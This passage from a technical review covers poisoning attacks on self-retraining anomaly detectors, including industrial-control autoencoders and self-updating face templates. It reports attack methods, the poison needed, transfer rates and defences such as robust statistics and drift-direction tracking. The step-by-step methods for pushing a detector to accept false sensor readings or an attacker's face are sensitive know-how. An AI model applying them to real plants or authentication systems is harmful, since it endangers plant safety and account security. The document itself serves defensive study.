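With 5 percent of the data, the attacker can raise the limit from 3 to 4.24, an increase of 0.41 times the original radius. If the radius were fixed, the same attacker could move the limit only 0.053 radii. With 10 percent or more, the attacker can raise the limit indefinitely. No set of numbers can have more than a tenth of its members three or more standard deviations above its mean, so if more than a tenth of the new batch lies at the old limit, the new limit must be higher.

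Robust statistics protect this limit better than they protect the centre of a high-dimensional sphere. If the detector used the median and a suitably scaled median absolute deviation, an attacker with 5 percent of the data could raise the limit by only about 0.08 radii, however many times the detector retrained.

An operator could instead set the upper limit at a percentile of the training data. Points inside the old limit can't push a percentile beyond it, so this kind of inflation can't occur. But combining a percentile with an admission rule can lower the limit at each retraining, even without an attacker. Suppose the detector flags the highest 0.1 percent of readings and discards them before retraining. The next limit then cuts off the highest 0.1 percent of what is left. If normal behaviour stays the same, the detector will flag about 1.1 percent of normal readings after ten retrainings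 and about 31 percent after a year of daily ones. To prevent this, the operator has to account for the discarded readings when calculating the percentile.

### Neural detectors in industrial plants

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, studied a detector built on an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. When trained on normal sensor signals, the network reconstructs similar signals accurately and unfamiliar ones poorly. The detector takes the largest reconstruction error on any sensor at each moment and raises an alarm if this value stays above a threshold throughout a short time window.

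The attacker controls a sensor and wants the plant to act on false readings. The sensor might report a low water level in a full tank, for example, so the control system keeps filling it until it overflows. The detector receives the same false reading as the control system, so the attacker first has to get the detector to accept such readings as normal without triggering an alarm. Kravchik and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains.

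This attacker replaces normal readings, so the compromised sensor supplies no normal data to pull the detector back. Limiting how much data each source contributes doesn't help, since every sensor supplies the same amount. The other sensors' readings still restrict the attacker, because the false signal must remain compatible with them. The centroid model gives a rough estimate of this restriction. In the 100-dimensional Gaussian data used earlier, an attacker with full control of one measurement could still move the centroid about 0.58 radii per batch. Normal scatter in the other 99 measurements would use up the rest of the allowance.

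Kravchik and colleagues first trained the network on all the clean data, then retrained it after each new piece of poison, using that poison and the most recent part of the existing training data. They left out anything the detector had flagged. This policy lies between keeping all the data and replacing the whole batch. They also tried drawing a fixed number of samples at random from the old and new data together. With random sampling, the attacker needed more poison, but the overall findings did not change.

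They devised two attacks. The interpolation attack repeatedly tries a signal partway between the last accepted one and the target, taking a smaller step whenever the detector raises an alarm. It closely resembles the attack on the centroid. The back-gradient attack works backwards through the network's training to calculate how a change in the poison would affect the trained network, then adjusts the poison accordingly.

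In tests on artificial wave signals, the original training set was as long as ten poisoning samples. On a signal that normally ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, the back-gradient attack needed between 12 and 85 samples to get the detector to accept a false reading that differed from the true one by 0.9. Those figures are for networks that examined 12 or more time steps at once. With enough time, the attacks could make the detector accept almost any target. The exceptions arose because the network's final layer can't produce values above 1 or below −1. This permanently limits how far the detector can move, whereas a centroid has no such limit.

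The researchers then used data from a small water treatment plant built for research in Singapore and simulated seven attacks on its level sensors. The table gives the number of poisoning samples the interpolation attack needed for networks that examined 2, 10, 20 or 30 time steps at once. The first column lists level sensors.

| False reading (alarm threshold) | 2 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
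|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIT-101, slow rise (0.1) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| LIT-101, high level (0.2) | 2 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| LIT-101, very low level (0.2) | 1 | 2 | 35 | 32 |
| LIT-301, very high level, first attack (0.2) | 1 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| LIT-301, very high level, second attack (0.2) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| LIT-301, slow fall (0.1) | 3 | failed | failed | failed |
| LIT-401, low level (0.1) | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |

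The interpolation attack succeeded in 25 of these 28 cases and the back-gradient attack in 20. With the threshold at 0.2, both slow attacks needed only one or two samples for every network, so Kravchik and colleagues repeated them at 0.1. The threshold plays much the same role as a sphere's radius, and lowering it was an effective defence. On the plant's data, they could lower it to 0.05 without causing false alarms.

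The number of samples the attacker needed doesn't follow a smooth law like the centroid formulas. To make the detector accept a very low reading from LIT-101, the attacker needed two samples against a network with 10 steps and 35 against one with 20. In the tests on artificial signals, the largest false readings needed slightly fewer samples than somewhat smaller ones, whereas with a sphere, a more distant target in the same direction always takes more samples. The researchers suggest that a false reading at the bottom of a wave may have come close to the height of a normal peak, and so more closely resembled the network's training data.

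Examining longer sequences usually made poisoning harder and only slightly reduced the detector's accuracy. Using two networks together, and counting an alarm from either one, made poisoning harder still. For a false reading of 0.5 on artificial data, the interpolation attack needed 8 samples against a 2-step network, 5 against a 22-step network and 62 against both together. Under the sphere model, two detectors attacked along the same line are no harder to poison than the slower one alone. The two networks may respond to a signal so differently that poison for one has little effect on the other. The test covered only two sizes of false reading.

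### How well poison transfers between networks

*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), a longer study, kept the same update policy and added data from two water distribution systems, one simulated and one a physical test system. Most attacks succeeded again, but the number of poison samples they needed varied widely. For the physical system, the interpolation attack needed between one and three samples against networks of up to 20 steps, while the back-gradient attack needed between 18 and 135.

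They also tested attackers who don't know the exact detector. They calculated back-gradient poison for a network trained with one optimization method, then used it on the same kind of network trained with two others. In the text, they report 32 successful attacks on the original network, of which 40 percent transferred to one alternative and 28 percent to the other. Their results table shows only 16 successes, of which 13 and 9 transferred. They seem to have counted each success twice in the text, so the transfer rates should be about 81 and 56 percent.

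Poison meant for an autoencoder failed in all 70 tests against a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in a signal. It reduced that network's error on the target by a similar amount, but not enough to hide the attack. Poison designed for short sequences usually worked on networks with longer ones, while the reverse usually failed. In those tests, the researchers added all the poison at once without checking whether the detector would have accepted it, which makes the attack easier than it would be in practice.

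In a working plant, the control system also reacts to each false reading. In a simulated chemical plant, Kravchik and colleagues raised the reported flow out of one vessel, so the controller began to close a valve. When the false readings stopped, the real flow was too low, so the controller opened the valve wide, which overfilled the next vessel and shut the plant down. Large false readings often triggered the safety alarms immediately. An attacker therefore has to predict both how the detector will learn and how the plant will respond.

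### Self-updating face templates

Some face recognition systems add new pictures of the user to the stored template to keep up with changes in appearance. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) studied systems that update the template without asking for a password and apply no stricter similarity threshold for adding a picture than for logging in.

The attacker can stand in front of the camera but cannot change the stored data or send images directly to the system. The attacker has one picture of the user and prepares a series of intermediate appearances between the user's face and the attacker's own. Each must pass as the user, because a series of rejections would make the system ask for a password. When the attacker knew the recognition network, more than 70 percent of attacks succeeded with fewer than ten additions to the template. When the attacker had to prepare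 the samples on a different network, about 15 percent succeeded.

According to Lovisotto and colleagues, earlier attacks by Biggio and colleagues gradually shifted the template towards the attacker until the system no longer recognized the user. These attacks are close to the centroid attack, and users would probably notice them and enrol again. Lovisotto and colleagues wanted the system to accept both the user and the attacker, and they found that the system's error rates hardly changed. A guard that pauses updates when false alarms rise would therefore be unlikely to catch this attack.

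Systems that compare a new sample with each stored one are especially vulnerable to poisoning. If a system accepts anything within a distance r of at least one stored sample, an attacker can place a sample r beyond the outermost one, then another r beyond that. Each addition extends the accepted region by a full radius, however many samples are stored, compared with 1/n of a radius for a centroid under average-out. The original samples can all remain, so the system continues to recognize the user. MemStream would have the same weakness if it scored records by the single nearest one in memory.

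Lovisotto and colleagues propose detecting attacks by tracking the direction in which successive updates move the template. Normal variation tends to push it in different directions, while an attacker has to keep pushing it the same way, as in the straight-line attack on the centroid. Their method detected more than 99 percent of attacks after two additions. They also tested it on ordinary changes in appearance that might push the template steadily in one direction. When the method was set so that the rates of missed attacks and false alarms were equal, both were between 7 and 14 percent, so a system that paused at every warning would block a noticeable share of legitimate updates.
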